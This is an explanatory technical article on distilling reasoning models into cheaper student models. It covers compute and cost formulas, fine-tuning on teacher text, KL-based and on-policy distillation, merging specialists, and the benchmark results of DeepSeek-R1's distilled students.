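# Distilling Reasoning Models into Cheaper Models

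## Why reasoning models are costly to run, and how distillation might help

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable or more expensive model, the teacher, so that the student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The technique is older than today's chatbots, but it has mattered more since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which improves their answers but makes each one expensive. If a student can learn the teacher's skill and run at a fraction of the cost, a developer pays for the teacher's outputs once and saves on every use afterwards.

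### Tokens, parameters and reasoning traces

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and each depends on all the tokens before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training compute is the arithmetic used to produce a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic used to run it, whether to answer a user or to generate text for training another model. Researchers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

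A reasoning trace is the chain of thought that comes before a model's final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes part of a trace in which the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and rechecks its steps. The model developed this habit without DeepSeek scripting it. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and was rewarded for correct final answers in the right format, regardless of how it reached them. As training went on, responses grew steadily longer, and accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

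The finished R1 generated 8,793 thinking tokens on average for a set of 2024 competition problems and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long trace, generated 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. The models also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because it shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training. It scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, while R1 scored 79.8%. Asking a non-reasoning model the same question many times is a poor substitute. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

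R1 also writes more on harder problems, using fewer than 100 tokens on "1+1" and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems. It therefore costs the most to run on the questions for which people want a reasoning model.

### What one answer costs

To produce a token, a model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, sets out in its derivation. A token therefore costs about two operations per parameter, an estimate that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made standard. Multiplying by the length of the answer gives the formula:

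compute per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule to give competing methods equal budgets. The word "active" is there because of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion for any one token. Its average competition answer then costs

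2 × 37 billion × 8,793 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

Had the same model answered in 711 tokens, the figure would have been about 5.3 × 10¹³, or one twelfth.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. The attention work per token grows with the length of the text so far, so the total over an answer grows roughly with the square of its length. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the factor of two holds only for large models or short contexts. For reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens, the formula is best treated as a lower bound on compute, and halving the length of a very long trace cuts compute by somewhat more than half.

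Training a model takes more computation per token than running it. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass described above. The total is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a student on a teacher's text takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text with the student. Generating the teacher's text takes additional computation.

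### Fewer operations per token, or fewer tokens

A developer can reduce two quantities in the formula. A smaller student does less arithmetic for each token, and a student that reasons more briefly writes fewer tokens. The second saving is possible even without a smaller model, by training a model of the teacher's size to reach the same answers in less text. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions, which suggests that some of its text is unnecessary.

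The two savings multiply. Taking R1's average answer as the starting point, and supposing a student with 7 billion parameters and a trace of 4,000 tokens, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Case | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 as it is | 37 billion | 8,793 | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Smaller model | 7 billion | 8,793 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shorter trace | 37 billion | 4,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |
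| Both | 7 billion | 4,000 | 5.6 × 10¹³ |

The cost in the first row is nearly twelve times the cost in the last. This comparison assumes that the student still gets the answer right, which is the hard part and can't be determined by a formula.

A smaller model can also lose its savings per token by writing more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what eight reasoning models cost on nine sets of tasks. In about a fifth of the pairings, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use, mainly because it wrote more thinking tokens. On one AIME problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 used about 500 thinking tokens and Gemini used more than 11,000. Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much, even though its listed price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. These are prices, and the companies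 do not publish parameter counts, but a small student model may lose its savings in the same way.

### Compute, memory, speed and price

Operations are the easiest cost to count, but they are only part of what a provider pays for. Erdil (2025) modelled the rest in *Inference economics of language models*. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, and the time per token depends on the slower of these two steps. Providers spread the fetching over many users by processing their requests in a batch. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, Erdil's simplest formula implies that the two steps take equal time at about 300 simultaneous requests for a model stored at 16-bit precision. With fewer requests, fetching is the slower step, so reducing the arithmetic alone saves little time.

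Mixture-of-experts models need much more memory than their compute per token would suggest. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token but has to keep all 671 billion in memory. At one byte each, storing the parameters alone takes nine H100s. A 7-billion-parameter student fits on one. Moving from R1 to such a student cuts the arithmetic per token about fivefold and the memory for parameters nearly a hundredfold. Long traces also take up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, separately for each user.

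A model can run faster without using less compute. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This takes slightly more total arithmetic, and the output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own. Erdil estimated that the method doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, at a fixed cost per token.

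In Erdil's full model, running DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second. At that rate, the average competition answer takes 76 seconds and costs the provider about one cent. The arithmetic alone would cost roughly a fortieth of that if the chips were kept fully busy. Most of the cent goes on moving data and on running smaller batches so that users do not wait even longer. OpenAI's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly explain that excess memory movement can leave chips idle even when each operation is fast.

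Price tracks compute even less closely, because it also reflects the seller's margin and strategy. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for Luna, the smallest model in that family, and credited efficiency. The specific gains it named, a 20% reduction in serving cost and a rise of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency, do not add up to 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cited competition from cheaper Chinese models. The same OpenAI announcement offered Sol, the family's largest model, at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, with no change in its ability. Price and compute sometimes fall together. Claude Opus 5.5 sells for less than its predecessor and, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), "requires less compute to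 serve."

Even an accurate price per token does not give the cost of a finished task. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured the cost of answering the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, including hidden thinking tokens. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.3 cents per problem. Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents per problem, roughly nine times as much. A difference of two problems is too small to rank the models by. The spread in cost within one model is more informative, with Fable's median answer costing about 10 cents and its most expensive nearly two dollars.

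### The affordability argument

Forethought's 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers do. Researchers and governments could examine these systems before anyone could afford to use them widely.

Distillation is a reason to think that this period would be short. The reasoning needs five premises.

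1. A capability first appears at high inference cost. Developers can often get a better result by letting an existing model work longer, well before they can build one that does the job easily. Forethought's example is OpenAI's o3, which the company demonstrated using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

2. The expensive system's outputs carry enough information to teach the capability. A reasoning trace shows the steps as well as the result, so it offers a student more than an answer key would. Whether it shows everything that matters is less obvious, and many commercial models hide their traces from customers.

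3. A cheaper model can absorb it. DeepSeek's small students of R1 are the best-known evidence, at least for mathematics and code. A skill might still depend on having many parameters, or on the long working-out itself, and then a student would copy the style and miss the substance.

4. The one-off cost is small beside the later savings. Someone has to run the teacher at full price to make the training text, and then train the student. Heavy use makes this easy to recover. By Forethought's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class, running the model overtakes pre-training (the main, early stage of training) as a compute cost after about ten billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Longer reasoning brings that point closer. For a skill that few people need, the sum may come out differently.

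5. Someone with access to the outputs will do it. The developer of the teacher always has access, and customers who can switch models easily give it a motive to cut costs. Rivals have the motive too, though perhaps not the access.

If all five hold, a capability that is expensive to run at first soon becomes cheap. A forecast that sets separate budgets for training a system and for running it would have to account for this drop in running cost.

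The premises must all hold for the same capability. Success at competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, supports the second and third premises there, but it is weaker evidence that they hold for running a company or designing an experiment. "Soon" should also be defined as a length of time, since anyone planning around the gap would plan very differently for a delay of three months than for one of three years. The following sections test the premises against the evidence, starting with what a student receives from its teacher.

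## Three ways a student model learns from a teacher

A teacher can give a student finished text to imitate, the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens at each step of that text, or a score for each token of something the student wrote. Text is the easiest to get, since anyone who can use the teacher can save its answers. Getting probabilities or scores usually requires owning the teacher or downloading its parameters. Developers often use more than one of these methods, one after another.

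All three methods rely on how a language model picks its next token. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In the formulas below, yₜ is the token at position t, and cₜ is all the text before it, including the question. T(yₜ | cₜ) and S(yₜ | cₜ) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss.

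### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Here the examples are the teacher's answers. The developer puts questions to the teacher, saves its reasoning traces and final answers, and trains the student to predict that text one token at a time. The loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ), where the teacher wrote y

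A token in the teacher's text adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, but about 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore changes the student most where it was unlikely to write what the teacher wrote.

Training a student on text written by the teacher is called off-policy distillation. The developer needs only the text, not any other access to the teacher. The two models can come from different families, since the developer can split the saved text into the student's own tokens. If the provider hides the reasoning trace, the student gets only the final answers.

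Developers rarely train on everything a teacher writes. In rejection sampling, they collect several answers to each question and keep only those that pass a check. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, describes a mathematics dataset for which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions to 95,164 problems. Another model compared the solutions with reference answers, and NVIDIA kept the roughly 545,000 judged correct. For programs that run on its own chips, NVIDIA compiled each candidate, tested its output, timed it, and kept the fastest correct version.

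The text that passes the filter is better than the teacher's average, so a student could in principle become more reliable than the teacher on a single try. But checking only the final answer lets through traces that reached it by bad reasoning. When the Qwen team prepared traces for the early training of its largest models, it also removed those that contained repetition or apparent guesswork, or whose summary didn't match the reasoning. Filtering also skews the data towards what the teacher can already do, because a question it never gets right adds no traces.

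The main weakness of this method is that the student learns to continue only the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, the text so far is unlike any it saw in training, and it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this compounding error, or exposure bias.

The longer a reasoning trace is, the more chances the student has to depart from teacher-like text. Suppose that it does so at random, on average once in every 10,000 tokens. Over 8,793 tokens, R1's average on competition problems, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁹³, or about 58%. Many departures do no harm, and teachers such as R1 write out some of their own false starts and corrections, which gives the student examples of recovery. But a smaller model may make different mistakes from its teacher's. *GLM-5* (2026),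 the report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a partial remedy. Z.ai left some wrong steps in its fine-tuning text but excluded them from the loss, so that the model would learn the correction without learning the error.

### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

A sampled token carries little of what the teacher calculated. If the teacher gave one token a 60% probability and another 35%, the saved text shows only the token it sampled. A student that trains on the probabilities gets both numbers. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described this form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), for networks that classify inputs.

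Their method includes a setting called temperature. A model first calculates a raw score zᵥ for each token v and then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of v = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

The temperature, τ, is usually 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities, which makes the teacher's less likely options easier for the student to learn from. With raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 2. Teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to τ = 1 afterwards.

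The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical:

loss = τ² Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) log [T(v | cₜ) / S(v | cₜ)], with both probabilities taken at temperature τ

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The factor τ² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the resulting adjustments to the student's weights by roughly that factor. Developers can add the ordinary cross-entropy on known correct answers, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) does for image recognition, and τ² keeps the two losses in proportion. NVIDIA used the KL loss alone, at τ = 2, to train the component of Nemotron 3 Ultra that drafts tokens for speculative decoding.

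On the teacher's own text and at τ = 1, this loss has the same target as plain fine-tuning, because the cross-entropy, averaged over enough samples, differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that the student cannot affect. Full probabilities reduce the noise but take more storage. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the storage for a single 16,000-token answer at 4.8 gigabytes. Many developers therefore keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The student also needs a vocabulary compatible with the teacher's so that the two models' probabilities can be compared token by token, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out. Few outsiders can get full probabilities from a commercial model, which is one reason developers so often fine-tune on text instead.

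KL divergence also has a direction, and the direction matters when a student is too small to copy its teacher exactly. The formula above is the forward version, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse version swaps the roles of the two models and weights each token by the student's probability. Suppose that tokens A and B each begin a good solution and C begins a bad one, and that the teacher gives them 49%, 49% and 2%. Two imperfect students would score as follows:

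| Student | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one good solution | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spreads evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is much lower for the even spread, because the student that commits gives B little probability. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the student that commits, because the even spread puts a third of its probability on a bad start. Someone who wants one correct answer would choose the student that commits.

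*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion. When students trained on short stretches of their own text, their average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 34% with forward KL and 43% with reverse KL. But the reverse-KL students gave less varied answers, and their lead disappeared when students were allowed many attempts per problem. The reverse-KL students were also a worse starting point for later reinforcement learning, which depends on a model trying different things.

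### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with compounding error directly by letting the student write the training text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by a US AI company, gives a simple version of the procedure:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of questions, and the training program records the probability it gave to each token.
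2. The teacher reads each answer in a single pass and calculates the probability that it would have given to those same tokens. It writes nothing.
3. The program subtracts one log-probability from the other to get a score for each token: Aₜ = log T(yₜ | cₜ) − log S(yₜ | cₜ).
4. An update of the kind used in reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive scores more likely in that context and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.
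5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, the score is −2.3. If the figures are 20% and 80%, it is +1.4. Averaged over the student's own text, the scores with their signs reversed add up to the reverse KL divergence:

loss = average over answers y written by the student of Σₜ [log S(yₜ | cₜ) − log T(yₜ | cₜ)]

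Thinking Machines shows how a teacher scored a 4-billion-parameter student's answer to a trick question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores were worst at the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, so the correction falls mostly on the steps that caused the failure. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the reasoning before it.

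Using fresh text in step 5 matters more than it might seem. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of answers the model had written itself. In theory, the model had nothing to learn from these answers, but it became worse at following instructions. The company's explanation is that any finite sample differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model a little, and from then on it is training on text from an earlier version of itself.

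On-policy distillation scores the student on how closely it agrees with the teacher, so the student also learns the teacher's errors. The method also depends on the student's starting point, because the teacher scores only what the student writes and can't reinforce a useful technique the student never tries. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on teacher text first, to teach it new kinds of reasoning, and then use on-policy distillation to make the good ones more likely.

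This method needs more access to the teacher than one of the other two methods and less than the other. It uses only one probability per token, so nobody has to store probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but the teacher must score text it did not write, in tokens that both models share. This is easy for a company with its own teacher but impossible for a customer who sees only a commercial model's answers. *OmniOPD* (2026) proposes a version that works without the teacher's probabilities by sending the teacher only the passages where the student was most uncertain.

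The teacher also normally has to keep running throughout training. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) removed that requirement by having the student write all its answers at the start and storing the teacher's scores. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 69.9% on the 2024 AIME in 30 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), compared with 120 for the standard method. The method worked reliably only when the same teacher had also written the fine-tuning text, and it loses some of the benefit of fresh samples. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this method does less well on tasks that involve searching for information over many steps, where student and teacher differ more.

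### Why token scores can be cheaper than rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains a student on its own attempts, so it too prepares the student for situations it will meet in use, but the student learns less from each attempt than it would from a teacher that scores every token. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt ran to 100 tokens or 10,000, and it doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. Most of the teacher's scores are close to zero because the two models agree about most tokens, so the scores for a 10,000-token attempt carry far less information than 10,000 rewards, but still much more than one reward.

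A teacher can also score an unfinished answer, while a reward is given only at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that the student and teacher disagree most early in an answer, when the student is choosing its approach. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on only the opening of each answer, and lengthened the opening as training went on. The student scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 44.2% for training on full answers, and its training used less than half the compute.

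Thinking Machines isolated the effect of denser feedback by making teacher and student the same size. The company trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps. Since distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. But distillation still depended on the original RL run, which had to find the skill by trial and error before the student could copy it.

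### The Qwen3 and Thinking Machines experiments

The best-known comparison is in the Qwen3 report. The Qwen team took one 8-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on text from larger Qwen models and trained it further in two ways, using only math and coding questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
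| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | not given |
| With RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than RL on every test with a tenth of the GPU hours. It also raised the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left that share unchanged. This suggests that the student learned something from its teacher that it would not have learned through RL alone, though the difference is only one problem out of 30.

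The Qwen team measured both figures directly, but they cover only the last stage of training. They exclude the training of the teacher, which also went through RL, and the fine-tuning that produced the starting model. Leaving out the teacher is reasonable for a company that, like Alibaba, has already built a large model and wants several small ones, but a company without a suitable teacher can't use the 1,800-hour option.

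Thinking Machines then tried to reproduce the result with public tools. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 questions, with answers already generated by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. To judge the saving, the company estimated how much more fine-tuning would have produced the same gain.

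| From 60% to about 70% on AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning, up to 2 million questions (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation (run) | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The first row is a projection for a model that nobody trained. Thinking Machines extended the trend from its smaller runs, in which each further gain required multiplying the amount of data, and estimated that 2 million questions would be enough. The claim that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute rests on that estimate. The factor is 9 if the teacher's text is already available, so that only the student's training counts on the fine-tuning side, and about 30 if the developer has to generate the text. The company also gives a factor of 18 for GPU hours, on the grounds that chips can score text very efficiently. That ratio results from counting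 no compute for the teacher's scoring.

These factors cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. The first 400,000 questions took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, including generating the teacher's text, which is about seven times as much as the distillation that followed. If both routes include that stage, the overall saving in compute falls from about 30 times to between four and five times. The section on break-even volume covers whether savings in use make up for this compute.

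Thinking Machines names Qwen3-32B as the teacher and counts compute on that basis, but according to a footnote it used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. That teacher was the same size as the student. The run is therefore good evidence that token scores transfer a skill quickly, but it doesn't show that they can transfer it to a model a quarter of the teacher's size. The Qwen team's experiment is better evidence for that, since its teachers had 32 billion and 235 billion parameters.

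Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result. They started from the untrained base model and gave fine-tuning and on-policy distillation similar amounts of compute. For the 8-billion-parameter student, distillation scored 44.2% on the 2024 AIME and fine-tuning 41.7%, but fine-tuning was ahead on the 2025 AIME and on MATH500. Fine-tuning also finished in 57 hours on a machine with eight chips, while distillation took 148 hours because the student had to keep writing new answers during training. Distillation had a clear advantage only outside mathematics, scoring 66.5% against fine-tuning's 55.4% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

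The two results are consistent if the value of on-policy distillation depends on when it starts. Early fine-tuning improves a student a lot for the compute it uses, so an untrained student gains little by skipping it. After 400,000 examples, each further point from fine-tuning takes far more compute, and on-policy distillation looks more efficient. The Qwen team also used this order, fine-tuning first and then on-policy distillation. This explanation is an inference from a handful of experiments, nearly all on Qwen models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The main reported savings in compute come from students of that size on one mathematics competition, and they could be quite different for a much larger model or for tasks without a short final answer.

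### Merging specialists into one model

In 2026 the largest developers have mostly used on-policy distillation for another purpose, to combine skills such as mathematics, programming, web research and conversation in one model. Training these skills together with RL makes them interfere with one another, and training them in sequence erodes the ones learned earlier. Developers can instead copy one model several times, train each copy with RL in a single field, and then distil all the copies into one student. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, notes that the teachers are usually the same size as the student and that their advantage comes from specialisation.

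In *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the specialists and the student all start from the same general model. The student answers a question, the specialist in that field scores each token, and the student updates, as with a single teacher. The paper compares this method with others in three fields, on a scale where 0 is the student before training and 1 is the specialist in each field. Distillation reached 0.94, joint RL 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' text 0.82, RL in sequence 0.78, and averaging the specialists' parameters 0.33. Xiaomi has used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among the other models trained with it.

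DeepSeek went furthest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced its joint RL stage entirely and merged more than ten specialists into one student. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each specialist:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

Here wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to specialist i. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary at each position because it found that scoring only the sampled token makes training noisy and often unstable. This combines the full probabilities of Hinton's method with text that the student generates.

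Z.ai trained GLM-5 with RL in stages, then used distillation as a last step to restore skills that had faded along the way. The teachers were the final versions of the model from earlier stages. Distillation needed only one attempt per question, whereas Z.ai's RL for reasoning needed 32 to judge which attempts were better than average. Thinking Machines had already shown the same effect on a small scale. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on company documents cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised it to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

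NVIDIA gives the most detailed account of how much gets through. It distilled more than ten specialists into Nemotron 3 Ultra over two rounds and calculated what share of each specialist's lead the student recovered. A selection of the results:

| Test | Student before | Student after | Specialist | Share of lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
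| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student beat its teacher on command-line tasks, probably because other specialists' skills helped there, and recovered the least of its teacher's performance on the hardest academic questions. NVIDIA attributes the weak recovery to the reasoning specialist's training on billions of tokens of new material from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. The student rarely wrote anything like the specialist's better solutions, so it could learn little from the scores. A short round of fine-tuning on the specialists' data beforehand helped greatly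 with office tasks and web research, but hardly at all on Humanity's Last Exam. Model size can't explain the weak recovery, because the student and specialist have the same number of parameters.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about whether a student should match all of the teacher's probabilities. When NVIDIA tried this, it saw no improvement, and results on some tests, including Terminal Bench, got worse. It suspects that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text unlike its own, and that a student matching all of them also learns the noise. Neither company has published a test that settles this, and the answer may depend on how closely the teachers resemble the student. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, so more training is not always better.

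Merging specialists does not by itself make a model cheaper to run. The cost of an answer depends on active parameters and tokens, as the formula in the previous section shows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and merging specialists into it does not change that number. The number of tokens falls only if the teachers write shorter traces, which is a separate goal with its own training methods. A provider saves memory by hosting one model instead of ten, and the developer may save on training. But someone who only wants mathematics answered pays as much per token for the merged model as for the mathematics specialist. When a developer reports using distillation, that alone does not mean a capability has become cheaper to use.

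Merging several teachers into one student can reduce the running cost if the student is also smaller than each teacher. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading system in which five specialists with 4 billion parameters each taught one student with 0.8 billion. The student needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as one specialist.

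## The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on text from R1's training run. It used only the simplest method from the previous section, fine-tuning on saved answers, without any RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the training recipe, the scores and part of the cost, and anyone can download the smaller models, so other researchers have checked the results. For mathematics and code, this is the best-documented public test of whether a cheaper model can learn what a reasoning model has learned.

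### How DeepSeek made R1 and the training data

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. RL on this model produced the early version, R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the training program scored every answer against the others in its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

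If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and built R1 in four steps. It calls the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

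1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable traces. These began as correct answers from R1-Zero. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The outcome, Dev1, scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.
2. RL on mathematics, code, science and logic questions, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2 and raised the score to 74.0%.
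3. DeepSeek used Dev2 to write most of a much larger set of examples, about 800,000 in all, and fine-tuned the base model again on these. This gave Dev3, at 78.1%.
4. A further 1,700 steps of RL, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers towards the end, produced R1, at 79.8%.

DeepSeek trained the students on the 800,000 examples in step 3. For each reasoning question, it sampled several answers from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the known solution. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This process produced about 600,000 examples. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software work. DeepSeek took some of these from V3's training data, and for some tasks it had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer.

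Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the 804,745 examples. They make up 92% of the 4.3 billion tokens because their traces average 6,000 to 7,400 tokens, while the general examples average only 1,400. Science and logic together contribute about 20,500 examples.

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on this set for two to three epochs (complete passes through the data). The two smallest Qwen models were versions Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics.

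### What the students scored

The table gives the percentage each model got right on a single try. GPQA Diamond covers science and LiveCodeBench programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Dev2 (wrote the traces) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Dev3 (V3-Base trained on the same data) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
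| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (no long trace) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Most of the reasoning traces used to train these students came from Dev2, which was somewhat weaker than R1, though people usually describe the students as distilled from R1. The 32B student scored only 1.4 points below Dev2 on the AIME, but 8.6 points below it on science and 6.3 on programming.

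Dev3 is effectively a seventh student, trained on the same data for the same number of epochs but starting from a model with 671 billion parameters. It beat the 32B student by 5.5 points on the AIME, 9.1 on GPQA Diamond and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench. Since the data was the same, the difference must come from the 32B student's smaller size or its base model's earlier training. Dev3 also did slightly better than Dev2 on three of the four tests. That fits the idea that keeping only correct answers can make a student more reliable than its teacher, although the gain is small outside the AIME.

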